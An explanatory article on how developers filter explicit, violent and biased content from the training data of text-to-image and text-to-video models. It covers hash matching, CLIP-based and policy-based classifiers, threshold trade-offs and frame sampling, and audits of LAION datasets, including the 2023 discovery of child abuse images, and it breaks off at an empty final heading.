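# Filtering the training data of text-to-image and text-to-video models: what it does about explicit, violent and socially biased content

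## What is claimed about filtering, and how do these models learn from data?

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture, and a text-to-video model turns one into a video clip. Both learn from very large collections of captioned pictures and clips. Much of this material comes from the web, which contains pornography, gore, images of child abuse and many stereotyped pictures of people. Developers therefore often filter the data, which means removing items from a dataset before a model trains on it.

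The best-known statement of what filtering can and cannot do comes from *Imagen Video* (Ho, Chan and colleagues, October 2022), which presented a video generator built at Google Research. The paper reports that internal testing suggested "much of explicit and violent content can be filtered out", but it also describes "social biases and stereotypes which are challenging to detect and filter". The team decided not to release the model or its source code until it had dealt with these concerns.

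The statement is rather vague. Ho and colleagues don't quantify "much", describe the tests, or say at what stage the filtering happens. The only filters they name check prompts and finished videos, and they ran both in internal trials. But the sentence about filtering comes straight after an admission that the model had trained on "problematic data". A reader can therefore take the claim to be about cleaning the training data or about catching bad videos after they are generated, and evidence for one would not support the other.

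The training data combined 14 million captioned clips and 60 million captioned images from inside Google with LAION-400M, a public list of captioned web images from the German non-profit LAION. The paper mentions no filtering of any of it. The developers of *Imagen*, an earlier Google Research image model, filtered part of their data to remove pornographic imagery and toxic language. But they also trained it on LAION-400M, which they said contains pornographic imagery, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and they withheld that model too.

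Google has since released video generators. Its technical report on Veo 3, titled *Veo*, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) both state that the developers filtered training videos for safety. The Veo report still lists amplifying stereotypes among the model's risks.

### How a text-to-image model learns

Training starts with pairs of images and captions. In public datasets, the caption is usually the alt-text, the short description that a web page attaches to an image for people who cannot see it. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, collected such pairs from a public web archive and kept those that scored high enough on CLIP, a model that rates how well an image and a text match. CLIP was used to rate only the match, so an explicit picture with an accurate caption scores well. The team tagged potentially offensive items but left users to decide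 whether to remove them. Some developers now generate captions by machine. Google, for instance, used its Gemini models to caption the Veo training data at several levels of detail.

A text encoder then turns the caption into numbers. In most systems the encoder is a separate model that has already been trained. Imagen and Imagen Video both use T5-XXL, a large language model that learned from text alone, and they keep it "frozen", meaning that training the image generator does not alter it. Even if a developer deletes every objectionable picture from the image dataset, the encoder keeps whatever it learned from uncurated web text. Google Research acknowledged that Imagen inherits the social biases of its language model.

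What remains is the part that draws. Most current systems use diffusion, which Google calls the de facto standard for image, audio and video generation. In training, the computer takes an image x and mixes it with random noise ε:

z = αx + σε

The numbers α and σ set how much of the image remains and how much noise covers it. The network receives the noisy image z, the noise level and the encoded caption, and estimates the noise. Its error is ‖ε̂ − ε‖², the squared difference between the estimated noise ε̂ and the added noise ε. After each batch of images, training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce this error. This is repeated across the whole dataset and at every level of noise, from light grain to near-total static.

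To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise. At each step, the network uses the prompt to estimate the noise, and the system removes some of it, until a picture is left. Unlike in training, there is no original image under the noise, so the network in effect fills in what training has made plausible for that prompt. Imagen first does this at 64 × 64 pixels, then uses two more diffusion models to enlarge the result to 1024 × 1024. Veo applies the same principle to a compressed version of the video instead of raw pixels, which makes learning more efficient.

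### What video adds

*Video Diffusion Models* (2022) reported that essentially the standard method for images also works for video once the network's architecture can handle a stack of frames. The network needs layers that relate frames to one another, so that a dog in one frame is still the same dog in the next. It also needs a way to keep the amount of computation manageable. Imagen Video first generates 16 frames of 40 × 24 pixels, at three frames per second. Six more models then add pixels and in-between frames until there are 128 frames at 1280 × 768, a little over five seconds of video.

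For filtering, the more important difference is in the training data. Captioned clips are scarcer than captioned images, so Ho and colleagues trained on both together, treating each image as a one-frame video. They found that the model could animate a scene in the style of a Van Gogh painting, which it had learned from still images. Nothing in the method limits this transfer to painting styles, so a developer who filters the clips but not the images should expect the video model to still learn from the unfiltered images.

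Google notes that a video can also reinforce a bias by exaggerating movement, gestures and other aspects of identity, which a still picture can do only to a limited degree.

### Why the output follows the data

OpenAI wrote in a post on the training data of its image generator DALL·E 2 that generative models are trained to match the distribution of their training data, including any biases in it. The distribution is what kinds of images the data contains and how common each kind is.

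The rule follows from the penalty described above. When several answers are possible, the guess that minimises squared error is their average, weighted by how often each occurs. A heavily noised image could have come from many pictures, so a well-trained network's guess is weighted towards those that were common in training under similar captions. Over many small steps from random starting points, the system produces each kind of picture roughly as often as it appeared in the data. Suppose nine in ten training pictures captioned "a nurse" show a woman. A model that had learned this dataset perfectly would draw a woman about nine times in ten for that caption, which is not an error by the standard of its training.

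Developers usually apply guidance at generation time, which moves a model's output away from the training distribution. The network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the system exaggerates the difference between the two. It replaces the prediction x̂(c), where c is the encoded prompt, with (1 + w)x̂(c) − w·x̂, where x̂ is the prediction without the prompt and a larger w exaggerates the difference more. Ho and colleagues explain that this gives better-looking samples with less variety, and that the samples no longer approximate the original distribution accurately. The training mix is therefore a first estimate of what a model will produce, and kinds of picture that are rare in the training data may be even rarer in the output.

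The mix of training data matters most for details the prompt doesn't specify. A prompt describes a few things about a scene, and the model has to fill in the rest, including the age, sex and skin colour of everyone in it. The model can also add violence that the prompt didn't ask for. Google gives the example of a user who asks for "a video of a civil conflict" and gets extreme gore, although many other videos would have met the request.

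Removing items can therefore also change the balance of the remaining data, even when nobody intends it to. OpenAI illustrates this with a toy dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter deletes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, the remaining data is two-thirds cats, and a model trained on it will probably draw more cats than dogs.

### Filters before training and filters in use

Developers use "filter" for two different things. Data filtering changes the dataset, and therefore what the model learns. An output filter blocks prompts or finished images when somebody uses the finished model, without changing the model itself. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between training-time and inference-time measures. Its training-time measures also include training a finished model further to make it safer, which is one use of fine-tuning.

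Current products combine training-data filtering with checks during use. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), classifiers help keep harmful material out of the training data. Once the model is in service, a language model screens each request, and a separate monitor checks the image generator's inputs and outputs. For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists checks on prompts, output frames and audio transcripts. When a product like this does not produce a requested nude, an outsider cannot tell whether the model was unable to draw one or a check blocked it.

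*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) reports that neither policymakers nor researchers have agreed on a definition of "data filtering". Some people use the term to mean removing the unwanted content itself, while others mean removing one ingredient of it, such as all pictures of children, so that the model cannot put children into sexual scenes. Both count as data filtering because they take items out before training, but they discard very different amounts of harmless material.

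Data filtering matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. People can use a closed model only through its owner's service, where the owner can check every request. But anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, change them, and run the model on their own machine without the output filter, so any remaining protection has to come from what the model did or did not learn. Sand.ai, for example, launched its video model MAGI-2 on 25 November 2026 and promised to open the weights as soon as possible, as 魏 and 鲁 reported in *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2视频生成模型* (2026).

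### How to measure a filter

Three numbers measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of targeted items that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that it was meant to catch.

They can look very different for the same filter. Imagine a million images, of which 10,000 are explicit, and a filter with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%:

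| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 9,500 out of 59,000, or about 16%. About five out of six images that this filter removes are harmless, because harmless images are so much more common in the dataset. The filter also misses 500 explicit images, which would become half a million in a dataset of a billion images with the same make-up.

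A developer can trade one kind of error against the other by moving the threshold at which the filter flags an image. OpenAI chose to favour recall for DALL·E 2 and accept the loss of good images. Its reasoning was that fine-tuning can always teach a model something new later, while making it forget is much harder. (For an open-weight model that argument has an awkward side, since strangers can fine-tune it too.)

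Recall is also the hardest of the three to measure. Anyone can check precision by looking through what the filter flagged, but checking recall requires finding the items it missed. In a collection of hundreds of millions of images, that means relying on a labelled sample and hoping it resembles the rest.

### Four claims to test

The sentence in *Imagen Video* runs together several claims that call for different evidence.

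1. **The material can be found.** This is a claim about classifiers and datasets, and recall, precision and the false positive rate are the right measures. It is easiest to test when the offending feature is visible in a single image. Some harm is not like that: Google describes a harmless caption, "image of a pig", that becomes degrading when it accompanies a video of a person from a marginalised group.

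2. **Removing it changes the model.** A clean dataset is only a means to this. The most direct test trains two otherwise identical models, one on the full data and one on the filtered data, and compares their unsafe rates, meaning the share of generated images that a safety classifier judges unsafe. A lower rate would still not prove that the ability is gone, because these models can combine things that they never saw together. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* raises this for child sexual abuse material (CSAM): a model that has learned about children and about adult sexual content may be able to produce it without having seen any.

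3. **The change lasts.** A filtered model might behave well on the day of release and differently after a user has fine-tuned it on a few images of what the developer took out. Tests of this have to include people who are trying to undo the filtering, and for open-weight models the record of what users did after release is evidence as well.

4. **The same method works on social bias.** Social bias here means a systematic link between a group of people and a role, trait or setting. Ho and colleagues were pessimistic on this point, and the way the models learn gives some reason to take them seriously. A filter judges items one at a time, whereas the nine-in-ten nurses above are a fact about co-occurrence, how often two things appear in the same image-text pair. Each of those pictures could pass any reasonable inspection.

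## How are explicit and violent items removed from image and video datasets?

Nobody can review a billion images by hand, so developers use software that compares each item with a list of known pictures, a list of words or websites, a set of labelled examples, or a written policy. Checking lists takes little computation but catches only what somebody has already put on them. Examples and policies also work on pictures that nobody has reviewed, but they cause false alarms, which can number in the tens of millions for a web-scale dataset.

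### Lists of known images, websites and words

To find images of child abuse, developers usually start with hash matching. A hash is a short string of digits that a program computes from a file to identify it. Hash-matching tools for this purpose use hashes that barely change when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture. The developer computes a hash for every image in the dataset, compares it with a list of hashes of known abuse images, and deletes any image that matches, without needing a copy of the illegal originals.

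OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for companies that build on its models, points to Meta's PDQ hashing system and, for video, YouTube's CSAI Match. The hash lists come from organizations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity.

Hash matching can't detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that nobody has reported, because it isn't on any list. Thorn, a US non-profit that develops child-protection technology, offers a classifier for new material alongside its hash matching, and markets both for checking training datasets. OpenAI states that it detects and removes CSAM from its training data and reports confirmed cases to the authorities. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), on the company's first video generator, gives more detail about checks on users' uploads, but not on training data. OpenAI rejects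 and reports uploads that match known hashes, and also runs Thorn's classifier to find abuse images that aren't on any list. OpenAI now has its own CSAM image classifier, whose model card is on the company's *Deployment safety* page.

Hash lists are of little use against legal pornography and most gore, because there are far too many such images to list individually. Developers can instead use a blunter filter that drops every image from certain websites or with certain words in its caption. This takes almost no computation, because a dataset like LAION-5B already stores each image's web address and caption, and the filter doesn't have to open the image itself.

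For the same reason, such lists miss a lot. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *LlavaGuard*, checked ImageNet, a widely used research collection of 1.3 million images that people had sorted into classes. They found a picture that mainly shows explicit nudity but has the label "bath tub", which no word list would catch. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the opposite error. To train an output filter, OpenAI first labelled generated images as unsafe whenever a text classifier had flagged the prompt, but then found that flagged prompts could still produce safe images.

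Google removed "unsafe captions" from the training data for its video generator Veo 3, according to the *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025). These machine-written captions should describe the footage better than alt-text does, so filtering them partly filters the footage too. But Google doesn't specify whether it removed the clips that had unsafe captions or kept them with other captions.

### Classifiers built on CLIP

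CLIP compares an image with a text by turning each into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It learned from about 400 million captioned web images to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. Images with similar content also get similar embeddings, so a developer can detect nudity by training a very small classifier on the embeddings instead of a large one on the pixels.

To build LAION's score for nudity and sexual content, labeled NSFW ("not safe for work"), Schuhmann and colleagues searched the older LAION-400M for images whose embeddings lay near keywords for five categories: neutral pictures, drawings, pornography, pornographic drawings, and "sexy" but not pornographic pictures. Adding images from two art collections gave them about 682,000 training images. Their first detector worked on pixels. In a hand-checked test, it caught 96.45% of the NSFW images and wrongly flagged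 7.96% of the harmless ones. They then replaced it with a small network on top of CLIP.

These rates can't be assumed to hold for the dataset itself. Schuhmann and colleagues report that 3% of LAION-5B's images were classified as NSFW, but a filter that wrongly flags 7.96% of harmless images and catches nearly all the others would flag at least 7.96% of any collection. Either the replacement filter was much better, or the harmless test images were harder to classify than ordinary web pictures. Half of them were drawings, so the test was not typical of the web.

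Sexual content is only part of what developers want to remove. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, used CLIP for a broader classifier, Q16. The name refers to a question in a standard form for documenting datasets, which asks whether any of the content could offend, threaten or upset a viewer. They started from two sentences, "This image is about something positive" and the same with "negative". For an image with embedding v and a sentence with embedding z, CLIP's similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

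sim(v, z) = v·z / (‖v‖ ‖z‖)

Each image is assigned to the sentence it is more similar to. This alone did about as well as a conventional image classifier with extra training for the task. Schramowski and colleagues then used labelled photographs to gradually adjust the two sentence embeddings so that images were matched to the right sentence more often, leaving CLIP itself unchanged. The labels came from a psychology database in which 2,716 people had rated images from immoral to moral. Training on 60 photographs gave an accuracy above 90%, and training on the full set of about 1,500 raised it to 96.3%.

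Q16 flagged 40,501 images in ImageNet, including swastikas, Ku Klux Klan robes and, in the class "screwdriver", a murdered person. But the classes with the most flagged images were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, and Q16 also flagged 397 images of spiders. Schramowski and colleagues recommend that a person review the flagged images, rather than that they be deleted, because what counts as offensive depends on how the dataset is used and the classifier may mainly reflect the values of its 2,716 raters. Schuhmann and colleagues, who used Q16 for some of LAION-5B's tags, warn that it can flag Halloween costumes and stills from films or games.

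A CLIP embedding summarises the whole picture, so small details can get lost. OpenAI had this problem with the output filter for DALL·E 3, which uses a small classifier on top of CLIP. OpenAI tested the filter on 64 racy images, many of them harmless except for one small area, and an early version caught one. Cleaner labels and better training settings raised that to 31. OpenAI then trained the classifier on harmless pictures with racy ones pasted over a fifth of their area. It also pasted harmless pictures into harmless ones, so that the classifier could not rely on detecting the pasting. This raised the count to 41, and checking three crops of each image instead of only the centre raised it to 50. A training-data filter with the same design would have the same weakness.

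### Checking images against a written policy

A CLIP classifier's training labels determine what it removes, so a developer who later decides to keep medical nudity must have images relabeled. With a vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input and answers in text, the developer can instead supply the written policy with each image.

Helff and colleagues trained two such models. Their default policy has nine categories, including sexual content, nudity, violence, self-harm and animal cruelty, and lists what an image may and may not show in each. Each model returns a rating (safe or unsafe), a category and a written reason. To make the models use the policy instead of memorising which images are bad, Helff and colleagues took images rated "unsafe", rewrote the policy to allow the category each image was in, and changed the correct answer to "safe".

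On 824 test samples, the larger model had a recall of 91% and a precision of 88%. A November 2024 version of OpenAI's general model GPT-4o had a recall of 56% and a precision of 81%, and a safety model from Meta classified almost everything as safe. Both of these comparison models are now old, and newer general models may do much better.

LlavaGuard rated about 20,000 ImageNet images unsafe, half as many as Q16 had flagged. It put 36,000 images in its category for weapons and drugs but rated only 11,000 of them unsafe. Helff and colleagues looked through Q16's selection and found that it had not separated harmless pictures of weapons from objectionable ones, which explains some of the gap. The lower count doesn't prove that LlavaGuard is the better filter, since nobody knows how many unsafe images ImageNet contains. In a separate check on several datasets, people agreed with LlavaGuard's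 safe-or-unsafe rating 88% of the time.

The main drawback is speed. The smaller LlavaGuard model needs 0.075 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Schuhmann and colleagues computed CLIP embeddings for all 5.85 billion LAION images in a week on 32 of these GPUs. The smaller LlavaGuard model would need about five months to process the same images on the same GPUs, and the larger model would take several times longer.

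### How OpenAI built the DALL·E 2 filter

OpenAI described its 2022 procedure for filtering DALL·E 2's training data in unusual detail. Staff first wrote a specification of the graphic violence and sexual content they wanted to find. For each category, they gathered a few hundred images that fitted the description and a few hundred that didn't, and trained a first classifier on them.

OpenAI used active learning, in which the current classifier helps select the images that people label next. It did so because a few hundred examples cannot cover a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, and labelling random images would waste effort, since nearly all of them are harmless.

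One round of labelling dealt with false positives. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold low enough to flag almost all explicit images, along with many harmless ones, and people labelled the flagged images. Most were harmless, so the labels mostly corrected the classifier's mistakes, and the labellers saw less disturbing material. But this round could not find explicit images that the classifier missed.

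To find the kinds of explicit images that its classifier tended to miss, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it, each on a different split of the labelled images, and tested each version on the images it had not trained on. OpenAI then searched the unlabelled dataset for images that looked like the missed ones, and people labelled the results. The training and search took minutes on OpenAI's computing cluster. Because the search starts from labelled examples, it can miss a whole kind of explicit image if none of those examples resemble it.

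OpenAI ran the finished classifiers over the whole dataset with a threshold that favoured recall. This removed about 5% of the dataset, including a larger share of the images of women than of the images of men. OpenAI said that most of the removed images did not violate its content policy. It did not publish the classifiers' recall.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This left more data to train on.

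### What moving the threshold does

A classifier gives each image a score, and the developer deletes every image above some threshold. Suppose a dataset has a billion images, 1% of them explicit, and the classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 4% at the chosen threshold. The filter removes 9.5 million explicit images and 39.6 million harmless ones, and leaves 500,000 explicit images in the data. The table compares this threshold with a higher and a lower one for the same hypothetical classifier.

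| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Explicit removed | Harmless removed | Explicit left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.5% | 8.0 million | 4.95 million | 2.0 million |
| Middle | 95% | 4% | 9.5 million | 39.6 million | 500,000 |
| Low | 99% | 15% | 9.9 million | 148.5 million | 100,000 |

Lowering the filter's threshold removes more explicit images, but it also discards more harmless images for each explicit one removed. Going from the high threshold to the middle one removes another 1.5 million explicit images and discards about 23 harmless images for each. Going from the middle to the low one removes 400,000 more and discards about 272 harmless images for each. A developer with plenty of data may accept that loss, but for a smaller team, losing 15% of its data could noticeably hurt the model.

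In the middle row, the filter removes 4.9% of the dataset, and four-fifths of that is harmless, which is close to what OpenAI reported for DALL·E 2. But we can infer almost nothing about OpenAI's recall from this match. A much worse filter, with a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 4.5%, would also remove about 5% of the data but leave five million explicit images behind instead of half a million. The amount of data removed is not evidence that a dataset is clean unless we also know the recall.

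Rechecking the flagged images with a slower model can reduce the trade-off. At the middle threshold, the fast filter flags 49 million images, which the small LlavaGuard model could recheck in less than two days on 32 GPUs. The developer could then put many of the harmless ones back. The 500,000 explicit images that the fast filter missed would stay in the data, because the slower model would recheck only flagged images.

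### What video adds

A clip of ten seconds has hundreds of frames, most of them nearly identical to their neighbours. It is cheaper to sample a few and run an image classifier on those. If a share p of the clip is explicit and the developer draws n frames at random, the chance that none of them shows it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter samples n frames independently at random from a clip that is one-tenth explicit, the chance of missing the explicit part is 0.9ⁿ. That chance is 73% with three frames and 43% with eight, and it takes 29 frames to get below 5%. These figures assume that the classifier flags every explicit frame it checks. If its recall is 95%, the miss rate for eight frames rises to 45%.

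Evenly spaced frames do better when the explicit part is one continuous stretch. Eight of them would miss it 20% of the time, and ten would always catch it. But checking more frames also produces more false alarms. If one flagged frame is enough to delete a clip and the classifier wrongly flags 4% of harmless frames, checking eight frames could wrongly delete up to 28% of harmless clips. The real figure would be lower, since a classifier tends to make the same mistake on similar frames.

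OpenAI checks two frames per second of finished Sora videos, or 40 frames for the longest clips the first Sora could make. Anything on screen for more than half a second should appear in at least one of those frames. OpenAI uses this rate to filter outputs, and describes its training filter only in general terms. Sampling training clips at the same rate would not take much computation. Ten million ten-second clips would give 200 million frames, and at the speed Schuhmann and colleagues reported, a single GPU could compute CLIP embeddings for all of them in about a week, not counting video decoding.

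Sampling more frames from a video doesn't help detect violence that is visible only in the movement. A hand on a shoulder could be part of a greeting or a shove, and a still frame may not show which.

Classifiers that look only at video frames also cannot detect a spoken threat or a scream, and both Veo 3 and Sora 2 generate audio along with the picture. OpenAI checks audio transcripts of finished Sora 2 videos, but these probably cover little besides speech. Google trained Veo 3 on audio as well as video. It reports filtering the training videos for "various compliance and safety metrics" but does not specify whether any of those metrics apply to the soundtrack.

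### What developers now disclose

OpenAI's accounts of its training filters have become less informative since 2022. In December 2024, OpenAI still specified that the first Sora's filters targeted the most explicit and violent material and some other sensitive content, such as certain hate symbols. It said the methods extended those used for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. For Sora 2, in September 2025, it described "rigorous filtering" and safety classifiers that help keep out harmful or sensitive content. Its only example was explicit material such as sexual content involving a minor, and the passage did not mention violence.

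A year later OpenAI used almost the same wording for ChatGPT Images 2.5, except that the classifiers now help to "prevent or reduce" the use of such content. Neither card gives a threshold, an error rate or the share of data removed.

The same two cards describe output filters much more precisely. In tests with adversarial prompts, Sora 2's checks stopped 96.0% of unsafe videos with adult nudity or sexual content (excluding those that used a person's likeness) and 95.1% of those with violence and gore. For the main ChatGPT Images 2.5 model, 1.09% of adversarial prompts produced an unsafe image that reached the user. Output filters are easier to measure because a tester can send prompts and count what comes out. Still, a developer could publish a training filter's error rates on a labelled sample, as LAION did for its first detector.

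Google describes its filtering just as briefly. For Veo 3, it reports safety filtering "according to risk areas" without naming the areas, and says it analysed the training data for potentially harmful material. The April 2026 card for Veo 3.1 Lite (Google DeepMind, 2026) refers readers to the Veo 3 card for everything about training data. For the newer Gemini Omni Flash, Google DeepMind covers safety filtering in one sentence, nearly the same as the one for Veo 3.

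LAION published the web addresses, captions and NSFW scores of its images, along with its classifier code, so outsiders can check what its filters flagged and look for what they missed. Outsiders cannot do this with the training data of Sora 2 or Veo 3.

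## What do audits find in datasets that have already been filtered?

Outsiders can audit a dataset only if its owner publishes it, so most of the evidence comes from audits of LAION's datasets. The main exception is Amazon, which scanned its own training data in 2025 and reported about 250 times as much suspected child sexual abuse material as it later confirmed.

### What LAION removed and what it only tagged

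Both LAION datasets come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues began with about 50 billion images. They discarded tiny files and captions of fewer than five characters, then used CLIP to measure how well each image matched its caption. They dropped English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the images. Of the 5.85 billion pairs left, 2.32 billion have English captions and 2.26 billion have captions in other languages. Language-detection software could not identify a language for the remaining captions, which are often names of products or places. The older LAION-400M has 414 million pairs and used a stricter CLIP cutoff of 0.3.

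The team screened for harmful content separately from these steps. It used CLIP embeddings to find and remove illegal images, but only tagged pornographic and otherwise offensive ones, leaving them in to encourage research on cleaning datasets. It recommended academic use only and warned users not to rely on the tags to make a "production-ready" subset.

LAION never tried to remove pornography from LAION-5B, so its presence alone is not evidence that a filter failed. Evidence of failure includes pornography tagged "safe" and any illegal image.

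The datasets list web addresses instead of images, so every developer has to download the images from the original websites. An auditor working a year later can't check any that have since disappeared.

### Ordinary words, pornographic results

In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) tested LAION-400M soon after its release by typing ordinary words into LAION's search page, which used CLIP to find matching images. Searches for "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) returned pictures from pornographic websites, as did searches for "big" and "small". Some results showed rape. Searches for words such as "CEO" and "terrorist" returned what the researchers considered racial and political stereotypes.

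But a search page shows only the images that CLIP ranks highest. If CLIP associates "Latina" with pornography, the page will look worse than the dataset is. Birhane and colleagues acknowledged this and then counted captions directly. They took every caption containing one of three words and checked whether the caption or web address also contained a term from a short list, such as "porn", "sex" or "hot". They then looked up how LAION had tagged those images.

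| Word in caption | Pairs | With a listed term | Of these, tagged "NSFW" | Of these, tagged "unlikely" to be NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 | 9,327 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 | 1,623 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 | 4,013 |

LAION tagged nearly all the others "unsure". Overall, only about 5% of the pairs with a listed term had the NSFW tag. LAION had estimated that under 1% of the images in the whole dataset were NSFW.

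These counts are weaker evidence about LAION's tags than they seem. "Hot" and "adult" occur in plenty of harmless captions, and if the check also matched parts of words, "hot" would have matched "photo" and "hotel". The three words also appear in only about 0.02% of the dataset's captions, and Birhane and colleagues chose them because searches for them returned such bad results. The audit shows that the data contained explicit images, some of them paired with everyday words for women and ethnic groups, but it can't show how much of the dataset is pornographic or how often LAION's tags are wrong.

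### Hateful captions beside harmless pictures

The 2021 audit also turned up inoffensive pictures with obscene or abusive text. Two years later, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, in *Into the LAION’s Den*, measured how common hateful text was. They drew 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, and ran them through pysentimiento, a free text classifier. It gives each caption three probabilities: that it is hateful, that it targets a particular person or group, and that it is aggressive. Their measure, the Hate Content Rate, is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold P:

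HCR(P) = 100 × (captions scoring above P) / (all captions checked)

The main comparison counted a caption if any of its three scores was above 0.5. The rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en, which would mean about 8 million such captions in the larger dataset.

That is an increase of about 15%. Birhane and colleagues give a more cautious figure of about 12%, which they get by comparing the top of the margin of error for the smaller dataset (0.304%) with the bottom of the margin for the larger one (0.341%). The rates in individual files cluster closely around each dataset's average, so the increase doesn't come from a few bad files.

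Birhane and colleagues conclude that making a dataset bigger makes it more hateful. The evidence for this is thinner, because comparing two datasets can't separate the effect of size from that of other changes. LAION had also lowered its CLIP cutoff from 0.3 to 0.28, which they mention as a possible explanation, and it may have drawn on worse parts of the web.

Birhane and colleagues split their LAION-2B-en sample at 0.5, the recommended cutoff for LAION's NSFW score, which depends only on the image. They found that 6.25% of captions above the cutoff were probably hateful, compared with 0.24% below it, a level they describe as "trace amounts".

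But far more images fall below the cutoff. If 3% are above it, as Schuhmann and colleagues reported for LAION-5B, 100,000 image-caption pairs would include about 190 hateful captions with flagged images and 230 with unflagged ones. Deleting every flagged image would leave more than half of the hateful captions in the data. Among those remaining captions, Birhane and colleagues found some about sexual violence against women attached to inoffensive pictures. They recommend filtering text and images together.

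A text classifier like this one can only count captions that resemble the hateful text it was trained on. It doesn't analyze the image, and it can't reliably distinguish an insult from a news report about one. One caption, a political headline saying Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, scored 0.90 for hatefulness. Birhane and colleagues knew of no research on how the tool handles different varieties of English, but they cite earlier work in which classifiers trained on hate-speech datasets flagged tweets in African-American English far more often than other tweets. Such errors make the absolute rates doubtful, but they matter less for the comparison between the datasets, since the same tool scored both.

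### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse, reported finding child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). US law did not allow his team to look at the images, so he had to find and confirm them by other means.

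According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), Thiel took web addresses that LAION's classifier had scored as unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares images with hashes of known CSAM. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that can lawfully view such material, checked the matches. Thiel then searched for images with embeddings close to the confirmed ones, because pictures of the same victim tend to cluster together, and had outside parties verify these too.

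The search covered more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). It found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the images came from many sources, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites.

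Thiel called the count a significant undercount. Hash lists are incomplete, and many of the links had died by the time he checked them. His search would also have missed any abuse image that LAION's classifier had scored as safe, unless it resembled a confirmed one.

LAION knew that its filter might let such images through. In 2021 one of its engineers wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to eliminate them but could not guarantee it had found them all. In August 2022 somebody told Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, about an entry that seemed to relate to paedophilia. Seven months later a LAION-5B engineer replied that the link was dead and that the team had removed it anyway. Thiel told 404 Media that LAION could have run a search like his before publishing.

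LAION withdrew both datasets on 19 December 2023. In its announcement that day, it noted that it had filtered for illegal content before release (LAION, 2023). According to PBS, Stanford called on anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete or clean it, and on websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator whose developers had used parts of LAION-5B.

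### The cleaned version

Eight months later, LAION (2024) published Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 suspected links. It found them by comparing hashes of its images and links with lists from three sources. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied 14 million hashes, which matched 1,129 entries. The Internet Watch Foundation supplied 2.2 million, which matched only 18. Thiel's 3,114 hashes matched 1,714 entries, many of which the Canadian hashes also matched.

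LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the number of links to CSAM known to its partners, because many of the links are probably dead. It also argues that this figure refutes estimates of many thousands. I don't think it does, because the method can miss even copies of known images.

Unlike PhotoDNA hashes, the exact hashes LAION used do not match resized or recompressed copies of an image. That may be why it found matches for only about half of Thiel's hashes, although LAION does not explain the gap.

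Dead links matter more for somebody downloading the dataset today than for existing models, because a link that was dead in 2024 may have worked when a developer collected the images in 2022.

Nearly all the matches had LAION NSFW scores above 0.95, and most were above 0.99, so a developer who had applied the recommended cutoff of 0.5 would have dropped almost all of them. This is partly circular for Thiel's matches, since he started from images with high scores. But LAION checked the Canadian list against the whole dataset and reports the same pattern.

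LAION released two versions. The first leaves out about 65 million pairs that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious words in their text. The second lowers the cutoff to 0.45 to remove most NSFW images, and leaves out 176 million pairs, about 3% of the original. Removing so many harmless pairs also makes the illegal links harder to find. If LAION had deleted only those links, anyone could have identified them by comparing the old dataset with the new one.

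LAION also deleted 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children. The links did not lead to abuse images, and LAION could confirm the privacy problem for only some of them.

Releasing a cleaned version of a dataset does not clean the copies that other people already have. After Re-LAION-5B came out, yjernite, a Hugging Face staff member, asked a user in *Legal issue(s)* to update or remove what seemed to be the original dataset.

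### Later discoveries

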